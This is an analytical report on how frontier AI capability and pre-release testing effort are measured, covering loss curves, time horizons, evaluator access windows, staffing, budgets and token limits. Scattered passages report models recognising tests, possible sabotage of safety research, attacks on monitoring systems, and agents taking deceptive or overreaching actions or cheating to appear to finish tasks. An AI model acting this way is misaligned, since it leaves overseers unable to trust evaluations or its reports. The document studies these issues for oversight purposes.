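On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The most telling evidence compares loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports:

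| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The scores of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ by up to 22 points, though their losses are almost the same. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet score 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capability but not a maximum.

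In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress perplexity misses, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best such models overall. So 52% of the progress (95% interval 35–75%) took place without any improvement in perplexity. Ivanov is unsure whether this result applies to the leading companies' private models, but it matches the pattern in Kaplan's figures.

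Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 100, the first has a loss per token about 23% lower. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would solve this if both companies used the same text. At present each uses its own, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves.

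The choice of text may affect the shape too. OpenAI measured perplexity on its own code, and recent models have trained more heavily on code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is partly an artefact. Ivanov's results are somewhat reassuring, because they changed little whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture.

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, has also worked poorly as a simple proxy for capability. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Better methods had raised capability faster than the amount of compute would suggest.

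### Companies' records of real work

Benchmarks show what a model can do on prepared tasks. Developers can also look at how their staff use the model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates its computing power.

Horizons from such records can be far shorter than horizons from benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with benchmark horizons at an 80% success rate. For the same models, the benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also estimated that the best model available on 1 September had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and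 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Growth in OpenAI's internal horizon between June and October was also much slower than the benchmark trend.

Part of this gap is expected, because METR warns in its explanation of the chart that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks it. Naam credits METR with recognising the problem and working on it.

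Naam answers three objections in an addendum: that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The first objection has some merit. Naam derived the benchmark horizons from index scores, and 26.7 hours at 80% success is well beyond the range where METR trusted its earlier suite, so the conversion could be off by a large factor. The second is difficult to check because Anthropic has not published comparable data.

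A modest share of impossible tasks could greatly shorten a model's measured horizon. Take the model from the example above, with its 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible, because the instructions are wrong or the data is missing, the model needs to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon drops to 7.5 minutes. If 19% are impossible, it drops to 90 seconds, and at 20% the model has no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could therefore produce much of Naam's gap without the model being any less capable. Real work does contain impossible tasks, though, and an employer has to deal with them.

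Even complete records could be interpreted in different ways. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, reasoned that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

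### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

METR's November assessment combined index scores with private company data. Mowshowitz reports that METR's central estimate had Anthropic's capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's contribution to the research.

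Mowshowitz writes that with only the public models, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including the models that Anthropic had not released makes that argument hard to maintain. An outsider who tracks capability through public releases can therefore miss an acceleration that the company's staff can already see.

Because of the redactions, the public case for the estimate relies largely on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Someone who accepts Lewis's argument about scales will want more than one index before trusting a precise factor of two.

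Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the baseline as the preceding twelve months, while Mowshowitz gives the nineteen months from March 2024. Cotra had not seen the private version, but worked out what a doubling would imply for Anthropic's researchers. Capability grows through more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes experiments and researchers' work. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments is fixed, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

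Cotra then raised the figure to about ten, because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement is some evidence for these figures, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra's figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

### Matching the measure to the risk

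The relevant success rate depends on how much a failure matters. A company that relies on a model to do its accounts needs it to work nearly every time. Someone using a model to break into computers may be able to try again after a failure. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 89%. For that kind of risk, even the 50% horizon can understate the danger, and Naam's internal horizons at 80% are irrelevant.

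| Risk | Measure to watch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long cyberattacks or sabotage by an AI agent | 50% time horizon on tasks of that kind | Too few long tasks |
| AI speeding up AI research | Company records, and index scores that include internal models | Outsiders see little of the evidence |
| Unexpected abilities in the next model | Pretraining loss, which is available before later training | Misses gains from later training |
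| Escaping human oversight | Tests of whether the model can evade monitors | The model may recognise the test |
| Help with biological weapons | Trials in which novices attempt safe stand-in tasks | Slow and expensive |

The general measures are least useful for biological risk, partly because METR's tasks are mostly about software. A high index score is a reason to run biological tests, but it can't replace them.

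The time horizon is useful for comparing capability with testing effort because it is a length of time, so doubling it has a clear meaning, as it does for days of access or numbers of staff. Its growth rate is more reliable than its level. But the horizon mostly covers work that software can check, so repeating the calculation with the Epoch index would show how much the answer depends on the measure used.

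## Days of access before release

The simplest measure of testing effort is the access window, which is how long an outside evaluator can use a model before its release. It is also easier to find than headcounts or computing budgets.

miclchen's compilation runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so anyone using an entry should look up the original document. Anthropic's system cards match the entries for the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

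In the table below, the figures for releases up to GPT-5.5 come from the compilation and those cards. The table also includes later releases. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government. The last column counts weekdays, including the first and last day and ignoring public holidays.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Published window | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
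| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September | 9 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | about 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 10–15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15–17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AI Security Institute | Less than a week, from 22 September | 5 at most |
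| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 9–10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days, from 13 November | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Checkpoints on 24 and 26 January, length not stated | 8 at most |
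| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AI Security Institute | No access before release | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 26 October to 13 November | 15 |

The table leaves out some older entries because they describe a whole testing programme. OpenAI's outside testers had access to snapshots of GPT-4o starting in early March 2024, about two and a half months before its launch, but OpenAI did not say how long any one tester had access. Google's outside testers had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks", and miclchen lists no access period for any later Gemini model.

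The trend depends on the evaluator. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from five weekdays for GPT-4.5 to at least 15 for GPT-5, then fell to about ten. The AI Security Institute's time with Anthropic's models went from at most five weekdays to six, then three, then none. SecureBio had more than twice as long with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-5.5. The series are short and evaluators do not all count the same thing, but together they don't show a steady decline.

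The data on length of access also have a gap in mid-2026. METR (2026) listed what OpenAI provided for the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, including a set-up guide for outside assessors, but did not say how long access lasted. It also gave no length of access for Claude Mythos 5 that month. The summary in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has one sentence on METR's testing, which gives the conclusion but not the length of access.

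### What the figures count

Some published access windows are in calendar days and others in working days, and treating them as the same unit can distort a trend. The AI Security Institute reported 8 days for Opus 4.5 and 3 working days for Opus 4.6. The 8 days were probably calendar days, because eight working days from 13 November would have run up to the day of release. They included six weekdays, so the window would have shrunk by 50%, compared with 63% if the difference in units is ignored.

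OpenAI's system card lists METR's work on o3 and o4-mini as lasting 15 days, while METR reported three weeks. Mixed units may also explain this difference, since 15 working days are three weeks.

An evaluator may have access to a model for longer than it spends testing it. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release, but described its evaluation as taking three weeks. According to Anthropic's system card, CAISI's week examining whether Opus 4.5 could help with biological threats included "at least 2–3 days" of probing. The same evaluation can therefore be recorded as seven days, five days or two, depending on whether the count covers calendar days, working days or hands-on testing.

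The time between the findings and the release also matters, because the developer needs it to fix any serious problems. METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the launch. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra only four days before the launch, but OpenAI had already acted on SecureBio's preliminary findings. If an evaluator keeps testing until the day before release, it gets more days of access, but its late findings are less likely to change anything.

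### When the model changes during testing

A long access period often covers more than one version of a model. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for 15 weekdays, but to the updated versions for only six of them. Time with the final version matters more for the release decision, but evaluators seldom publish it separately.

The AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported that the released model refused harmless requests somewhat less often than the snapshot and remarked somewhat more often that it might be in a test. Anthropic saw no significant change in behaviour related to sabotage, so it expected that the institute would still find no sabotage in the released model. This inference is reasonable, but the developer made it, and the institute had warned that evaluation awareness complicated its results. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that the institute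 later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model. Such a check takes little effort and makes the earlier days of testing much more valuable.

The institute couldn't properly make such a check for GPT-5.5. Transformer reports that OpenAI relied on its own red-teaming campaigns (organised attempts to break the safeguards) to confirm that the launch configuration blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks it had verified.

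A short testing period affects slow tests most. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots, including the final one. Its trials with human experts took longer, so it ran them on an earlier snapshot and used the automated scores to argue that this snapshot and the final one were equally capable. In one trial, experts had four days to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, twice as long as in the equivalent trial for Claude Opus 4. If trials keep getting longer while the time between releases shrinks, developers will have to run them on earlier and earlier versions.

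Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, identify a drawback of long access windows: the version evaluators receive may differ too much from the one the developer eventually releases. Giving evaluators a long window on an early checkpoint and then a few days on the final one would avoid most of the problem.

### Overlapping windows and unclear endings

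Evaluators usually work at the same time. The AI Security Institute, CAISI and Apollo Research all tested Opus 4.6 in the run-up to its release. Adding up their days of access gives a rough measure of total effort, but not of how long the model was under scrutiny. Three evaluators with a week each can do the same work in parallel in a third of the time it would take in sequence, but they lose the chance to build on each other's findings.

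According to Axios, researchers often share a single access point with other testers, and its usage is capped. Ten days of shared access can therefore allow less testing than five days of exclusive access.

Even the end of an access window can be unclear when a model is released in stages. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners before any wider release. An evaluator could count back from the day the partners got the model or the day the public did, and the results might differ by weeks.

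Claude Mythos Preview shows the same difficulty more clearly. Anthropic decided not to release it generally and gave it only to partner organisations for defensive cybersecurity. The system card's passage on external testing lists the risk areas, including cyberattacks and loss of control, but doesn't name the testers or give dates. Anthropic does say that it made the first early version available to staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal alignment review, which was the relevant window for the risk of the model misbehaving inside the company. This was the first time Anthropic had arranged such a review, and it did so because it was worried about damage to its own systems.

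### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

The clearest case of too short a window is Apollo Research's testing of Opus 4.6. Apollo specialises in testing whether models deceive or scheme. Anthropic gave it one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January, then released the model on Thursday 5 February. That left at most eight weekdays for testing, and miclchen notes that Apollo has indicated the actual testing time was shorter than the gap between the dates.

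In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo therefore judged that it could learn little more about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and that these would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. According to the summary it co-wrote for the system card, Apollo's testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

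Apollo could have published its preliminary result with a caveat, but many readers would have remembered only that Apollo tested the model and found nothing terrible. By declining, Apollo avoided lending its name to a conclusion it couldn't support. Anthropic also deserves some credit for printing the statement. But it released the model based on other evidence, so the missing assessment had no visible effect on the schedule.

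The AI Security Institute had less time than Apollo's upper limit, yet it did report results. In three working days it tested whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research when used inside an AI company, and found no instance of it. It also compared how well three Claude models recognised tests:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
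| Picked out the test from two conversations, when asked | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test, when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The institute could work this quickly because it had already built its testing software for Opus 4.5. The software generates coding sessions that models struggle to tell from real use, at least when the task is harmless. This may be why Opus 4.6 seldom mentioned being evaluated in the institute's tests but often did in Apollo's. The institute cautioned that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and only one route to harm, and that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it.

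The shortest useful access period depends on what the evaluator still has to build. Suppose a set of tests takes three days to run and a new set takes 15 days to develop. An evaluator whose old tests still work can produce a full result in three days. One whose tests have stopped working gets little from eight days and not much more from 12, but can produce a full result in 18. The evidence therefore doesn't increase steadily with effort measured in days.

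New models can push evaluators from the first situation into the second. When asked about a single conversation, Opus 4.6 correctly identified a test more than three times as often as Opus 4.5, which had come out ten weeks earlier. This made the institute's sabotage result harder to interpret, and the institute had half as much time to work on it as it had for Opus 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can use existing tools to find obvious vulnerabilities and roughly gauge a model's capabilities, but usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat tests that failed. Most of the windows in the table are three weeks or less, and all are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. METR's time-horizon measurement takes at least one to two weeks with an existing suite,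 so it would barely have fitted into the seven days METR had with GPT-4.5.

They assume that staffing stays the same, so a longer window means more expert hours. A larger team could make up for some lost time, for example by writing several new tests at once, but it could not shorten a trial that takes each participant four days.

Some problems would remain no matter how many days of access evaluators had. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and still considered none of its time-horizon estimates robust, because they depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. METR also wrote that outsiders cannot establish in a traditional pre-release evaluation whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, because doing so would require deep access to internal systems.

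### Testers' accounts of shrinking windows

Complaints about short testing times predate most of the entries in the table. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

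The public record partly supports the newspaper's account. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and METR had access to GPT-4.5 for a week. But METR's work on o3, which OpenAI released in the same month as the article, lasted two to three weeks, and its work on GPT-5 that summer lasted three weeks. Different testers could have had very different experiences of the same release. GPT-4 is also a generous baseline because its testers started from almost nothing.

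OpenAI's reply is persuasive for tests that already exist, but weaker for work that requires people to think of a new experiment, as Apollo needed to do for Opus 4.6.

Mowshowitz had previously criticised OpenAI for very short evaluation periods. By early 2026 Mowshowitz was also criticising Anthropic, complaining in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company was releasing models a month or two apart and giving outside testers only days. Mowshowitz would probably have been comfortable with the release of Opus 4.6 if it had been properly tested, but wasn't entirely sure.

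Frequent releases make this hard to fix by lengthening access windows alone. If a company releases a model every month and gives an evaluator four weeks with each, the evaluator will finish testing one model about when the next arrives. An evaluator that works with three such companies would always have three models to test, so it would need more staff or have to skip some releases.

The testers who told Axios in July 2026 that they had days instead of weeks were anonymous, and Axios did not report how many there were or which models they meant. No window in the table falls between April and September of that year, so the public figures can't show whether the testers were right. The later windows of 10 and 15 weekdays are longer than the testers described, but long windows may be the most likely to become public.

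Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to unreleased models voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them, and that short testing windows are one consequence. This would also make testers reluctant to complain by name. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, shares METR's concern that a model can do harm before release. A longer window just before release wouldn't solve that problem.

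### The US request to test first

Governments can shorten a testing window too, by deciding who gets a model first. In September 2026 the White House Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

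Anthropic appeared to have complied already. It had not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, and it announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model. It said it was working with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Both companies declined to comment on the request.

The request may not fully explain the missing test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a government review, yet the institute was able to test it. Anthropic had since paused some external cyber evaluations after an incident caused partly by failures in security controls. Either the request or the pause could have kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

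The order of testing affects the length of each evaluator's window most when the release date is fixed. If a checkpoint is ready 15 working days before release and American testers have exclusive access for the first ten, the British institute has five left, or none if the Americans need all 15. However, the later evaluator is likely to receive something closer to the final model, and it could build on the first evaluator's findings if the first government was willing to share them.

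On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give the British institute early access without defying the government. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded when Reuters asked about the report (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The institute's access still depends on whether developers offer their models and how early they do so.

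## People, computing power and money

Person-days account for how many people used the access, which an access window doesn't show. One person-day is one evaluator working for one day, so the total is the number of evaluators multiplied by the number of working days.

Two METR exercises in 2026 each lasted three weeks but differed in staffing. In the one METR described in March, one of its employees attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. A similar exercise at OpenAI, which METR described in October, involved two people. If everyone worked full time, the exercise took about 15 person-days at Anthropic and about 30 at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

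METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic was far larger. It took two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or about 138 person-days. METR would have needed 14 people to do that much work in the ten business days it had with Claude Mythos 5.1.

Headcounts for pre-release testing are rarer. One of the largest is for GPT-5, which more than 70 experts from Microsoft's red team tested in 2025. The headcount doesn't show how many person-days the testing took. The total would be about 70 if each expert spent one day on the model, but more than 1,000 if each spent three weeks.

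Microsoft also isn't independent of OpenAI. It had invested billions of dollars in the company and sold OpenAI's models to its own customers. Under the criteria Anthropic published in October 2026, an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates, which rules Microsoft out. Its experts may still have been thorough, since any problem they missed would hurt Microsoft's customers. But their work is closer to OpenAI's own testing than to METR's.

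Even a complete count of person-days during the access window can miss much of the work, because evaluators can read benchmark scores before the window opens or after it closes. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks AI's contribution to research. METR used its ten days of access to the model for a small number of extra tests.

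### Evaluators' staff and budgets

METR's staff page lists 25 technical staff and seven people in operations, in addition to its leadership and policy staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges argues that METR is too small to record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it, and doubts that more than a few of its staff work on evaluations.

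METR has a heavy workload for such a small organisation. Between March and November 2026 it published summaries of its work on at least four models, four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, two accounts of attacks on monitoring systems, a risk report covering four companies, and a November update on model capabilities that had 11 contributors. It also investigated the Hugging Face break-in. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees were working inside Anthropic by October, about a sixth of the staff if the figure of 35 is right. METR warns that because of its limited capacity, it may measure a model's time horizon long after release or not at all.

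METR's income has grown quickly. *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in Impala's nonprofit database, lists revenue of $13.6 million and an operating budget of $8.2 million. Impala dates these figures to 2025, but they probably come from the same filing as the revenue of about $14 million that GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* lists for fiscal 2024. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

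Donors may pay their commitments over several years, so commitments are not the same as annual income. Spending the $71 million over three years would give METR about $24 million a year, nearly three times the earlier budget, while spending it all in one year would be almost nine times that budget.

Governments started with roughly similar sums. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. For fiscal 2024, the US Congress made up to $10 million available to the American institute that later became CAISI. METR has since raised about seven times that amount in half a year. Adding up these organisations' budgets would count some money twice, because the British institute is one of METR's funders.

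Developers spend far more. In September 2024 CNBC reported that OpenAI expected about $3.7 billion in revenue that year and a loss of about $5 billion, which implies spending of almost $9 billion. If METR's $8.2 million is for the same year, OpenAI spent about a thousand times as much.

That ratio is weak evidence of whether METR had enough money. Much of a developer's spending goes to training models and serving customers. If twice as many people use the same model, the developer's computing bill rises, but a test for biological weapons knowledge costs the same. The ratio also leaves out OpenAI's own safety testing, other outside evaluators, and the free tokens that METR receives. It would be better to compare the cost of testing a model with the cost of developing it, or to track both over several years.

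The comparison matters more for hiring, because evaluators and developers want the same people. Beth Barnes of METR, posting as elizabethbarnes, says that growing the team is the central constraint on METR's research and its monitoring of the industry. METR needs staff who might otherwise work at a leading AI company, so rising pay at those companies makes its recruitment depend on fundraising. The pool of candidates is also small. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been close-knit. Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR.

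Hiring new evaluators takes time, even with new money. In its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, METR reported hiring researchers from top PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit, and moving some of its best infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs. Yet haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes someone at METR who says that it and similar groups feel "woefully under-resourced compared to the scale and pace of AI development." The same person says METR is struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, respond to developers' safety claims, and run all the assessments that companies and governments request.

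### Why each test costs more

METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows why benchmarks are a bottleneck. METR wanted a quick upper limit on what the model could do, so it ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and the tasks were not hard enough to set a limit. METR wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to set one by capability testing alone. More days with the model would have helped only if METR had used them to write those tasks.

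Harder tasks are usually longer. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and Epoch AI, a model must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. By mid-2026, AI agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks.

To measure a time horizon, evaluators also need human baselines, which are records of how long people take on the same tasks. Suppose an evaluator has 50 tasks, pays for three human attempts at each, and pays $100 an hour:

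| Length of each task | Hours of human work | Cost | Eight-hour person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 750 | $75,000 | 94 |
| 20 hours | 3,000 | $300,000 | 375 |
| 100 hours | 15,000 | $1.5 million | 1,875 |

The cost of baselines rises in proportion to the length of the tasks, so going from 5-hour to 100-hour tasks multiplies it by 20. An evaluator that starts at 5 hours and lengthens its tasks as fast as models' time horizons are growing, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach 100 hours in about 16 months. Baselines for a single test suite would then cost 18% of METR's $8.2 million budget.

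Failed attempts also raise the cost. If a third of the attempts at 100-hour tasks fail and the evaluator wants to time three successful attempts at each task, it has to pay for about 225 attempts instead of 150, at a cost of $2.25 million. This assumes that people who fail work as long as those who succeed. Some will give up early, which costs less, but others may work well over 100 hours.

An evaluator can save money by timing one person per task, which cuts the cost from $1.5 million to $500,000, or by asking experts to estimate the times. Both make the measurement less reliable, because a single person may be unusually fast or slow, and experts may misjudge how long work takes when nobody has done it. Using fewer tasks also saves money, but it widens the confidence interval.

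Better AI could also make participants harder to find. In a follow-up to its study of how much AI speeds up software developers, METR found that some developers declined to take part or kept some tasks out of it because they expected AI to speed up the work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February calls the method unreliable as a result. Evaluators who need people to work without AI may face the same reluctance, though someone hired to do a baseline gives up less than a developer with their own work to finish.

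Longer tasks also make the model's runs longer. If a model works five times as fast as a person, it needs one hour for a 5-hour task and 20 hours for a 100-hour task. An evaluator can run many copies of the model at once, so long runs need not use up the whole access window. But if a one-hour run fails because of a fault in the test, the evaluator can fix the fault and try again the same morning. With 20-hour runs, even round-the-clock work allows at most 12 successive attempts in ten days.

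After a test is run, someone has to check the results. METR studied AI agents at four companies and found that the agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks to finish them or appear to have finished. Evaluators therefore have to look most carefully for cheating on these tasks, which also produce the longest records.

For some tests, the materials cost as much as the labour. EquiStamp estimates that one unpublished software flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, so the flaws for a benchmark with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone had built the tests. A test also loses much of its value once the software's maker finds and fixes the flaw, which might happen soon. Canal told Axios that one leading AI company dismissed the concern and suggested that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. That would save money, but it would mean using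 a capable hacking model on systems whose owners had not agreed to take part.

### Tokens and rate limits

Evaluators also need a lot of computing power, and for an unreleased model they usually have to get it from the developer. In July 2026, testers told Axios that their access points were shared and rate-limited. They soon reached the limits and could not run large or thorough evaluations before release.

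Long tasks make such limits much more restrictive. An AI agent works in steps, and at each step the model usually rereads the instructions and everything it has done so far. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to this record. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and so on, so a run of n steps requires about

1,000 × n(n + 1) / 2

input tokens. For 200 steps, this is about 20 million tokens. For 400 steps, it is about 80 million, so doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the reading. In practice, software often shortens or summarises the earlier steps, which slows the growth.

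Suppose an evaluator runs a model six times on each of 50 tasks, using 20 million tokens a run. The evaluation needs 6 billion tokens. If four testers equally share a limit of 2 million tokens a minute, the evaluator gets 500,000 a minute, and the evaluation takes more than eight days of continuous use. If runs twice as long use four times as many tokens, it takes about 33 days. Nearly all the access windows published since 2024 are shorter than 33 days.

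METR's October 2026 proposal asked for a limit of about 400 million input tokens a minute. At that rate, the model in this example could process the 6 billion tokens in 15 minutes, or the 24 billion needed for the longer runs in an hour. The runs themselves would take longer because each step has to wait for the one before, so the token limit would no longer be the bottleneck.

METR could hardly afford to buy this much. Assuming a price of $5 per million tokens, 400 million tokens a minute would cost $2,000 a minute, or $2.9 million a day, and the whole $71 million would last about 25 days. The bill would probably be lower, because evaluators would seldom use the maximum rate for long and developers often charge much less for text the model has already read. Even at a tenth of the price, continuous use would exhaust the money in about eight months.

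METR takes no money from AI companies and does not accept donations from employees of frontier developers. But it relies on what it calls significant free tokens from the companies, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Gyges objects that accepting millions of dollars' worth of tokens is not independence, because tokens are the companies' main product.

The objection is weaker for tests of unreleased models than for METR's general research. Only the developer can supply tokens for an unreleased model, and charging for them would leave METR just as dependent on the developer's permission, with less money for staff. In general research, if a company could slow down much of METR's work by withdrawing free tokens, METR would be operationally dependent on that company, which an evaluator shouldn't be under Anthropic's own criteria.

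Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that limited access and expensive benchmarks, like short testing windows, seem to result from testing being voluntary. This is convincing for rate limits, which the developer sets and could raise for an evaluator. It explains the cost of benchmarks less well, because a legal right to test models would not make a software flaw cheaper or shorten a 100-hour human baseline.

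### Can AI do the evaluators' work?

If AI models could do more of the testing, an evaluator with 35 employees might keep up without hiring hundreds more. Evaluators have already automated a lot of this work. METR has released Hawk, its software for running very large numbers of evaluations in the cloud, and at least one government unit has used it. METR has also improved its automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance in its tests.

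AI can speed up human researchers as well. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

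If METR's 25 listed technical staff got the same benefit in all their work, they could do the work of 45 people using the older model. But the models they test are also improving. Fable 5 came out about four months after Opus 4.6, and at the recent rate of growth, time horizons slightly more than double in that time. If the work of building a test grows in proportion to the length of its tasks, it would have grown to about 2.2 times what it was, while the staff became 1.8 times as fast. Each test would then take about 20% more staff time.

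The pilot also used a task that suits AI. Timing a program shows whether it runs faster, so a model can try many changes and keep the ones that work. Someone designing an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring and work out how a model might pass without having the ability being tested, and may not discover a mistake until months later.

Models failed at this kind of work in METR's November 2026 update, when METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but thought the question needed much more study.

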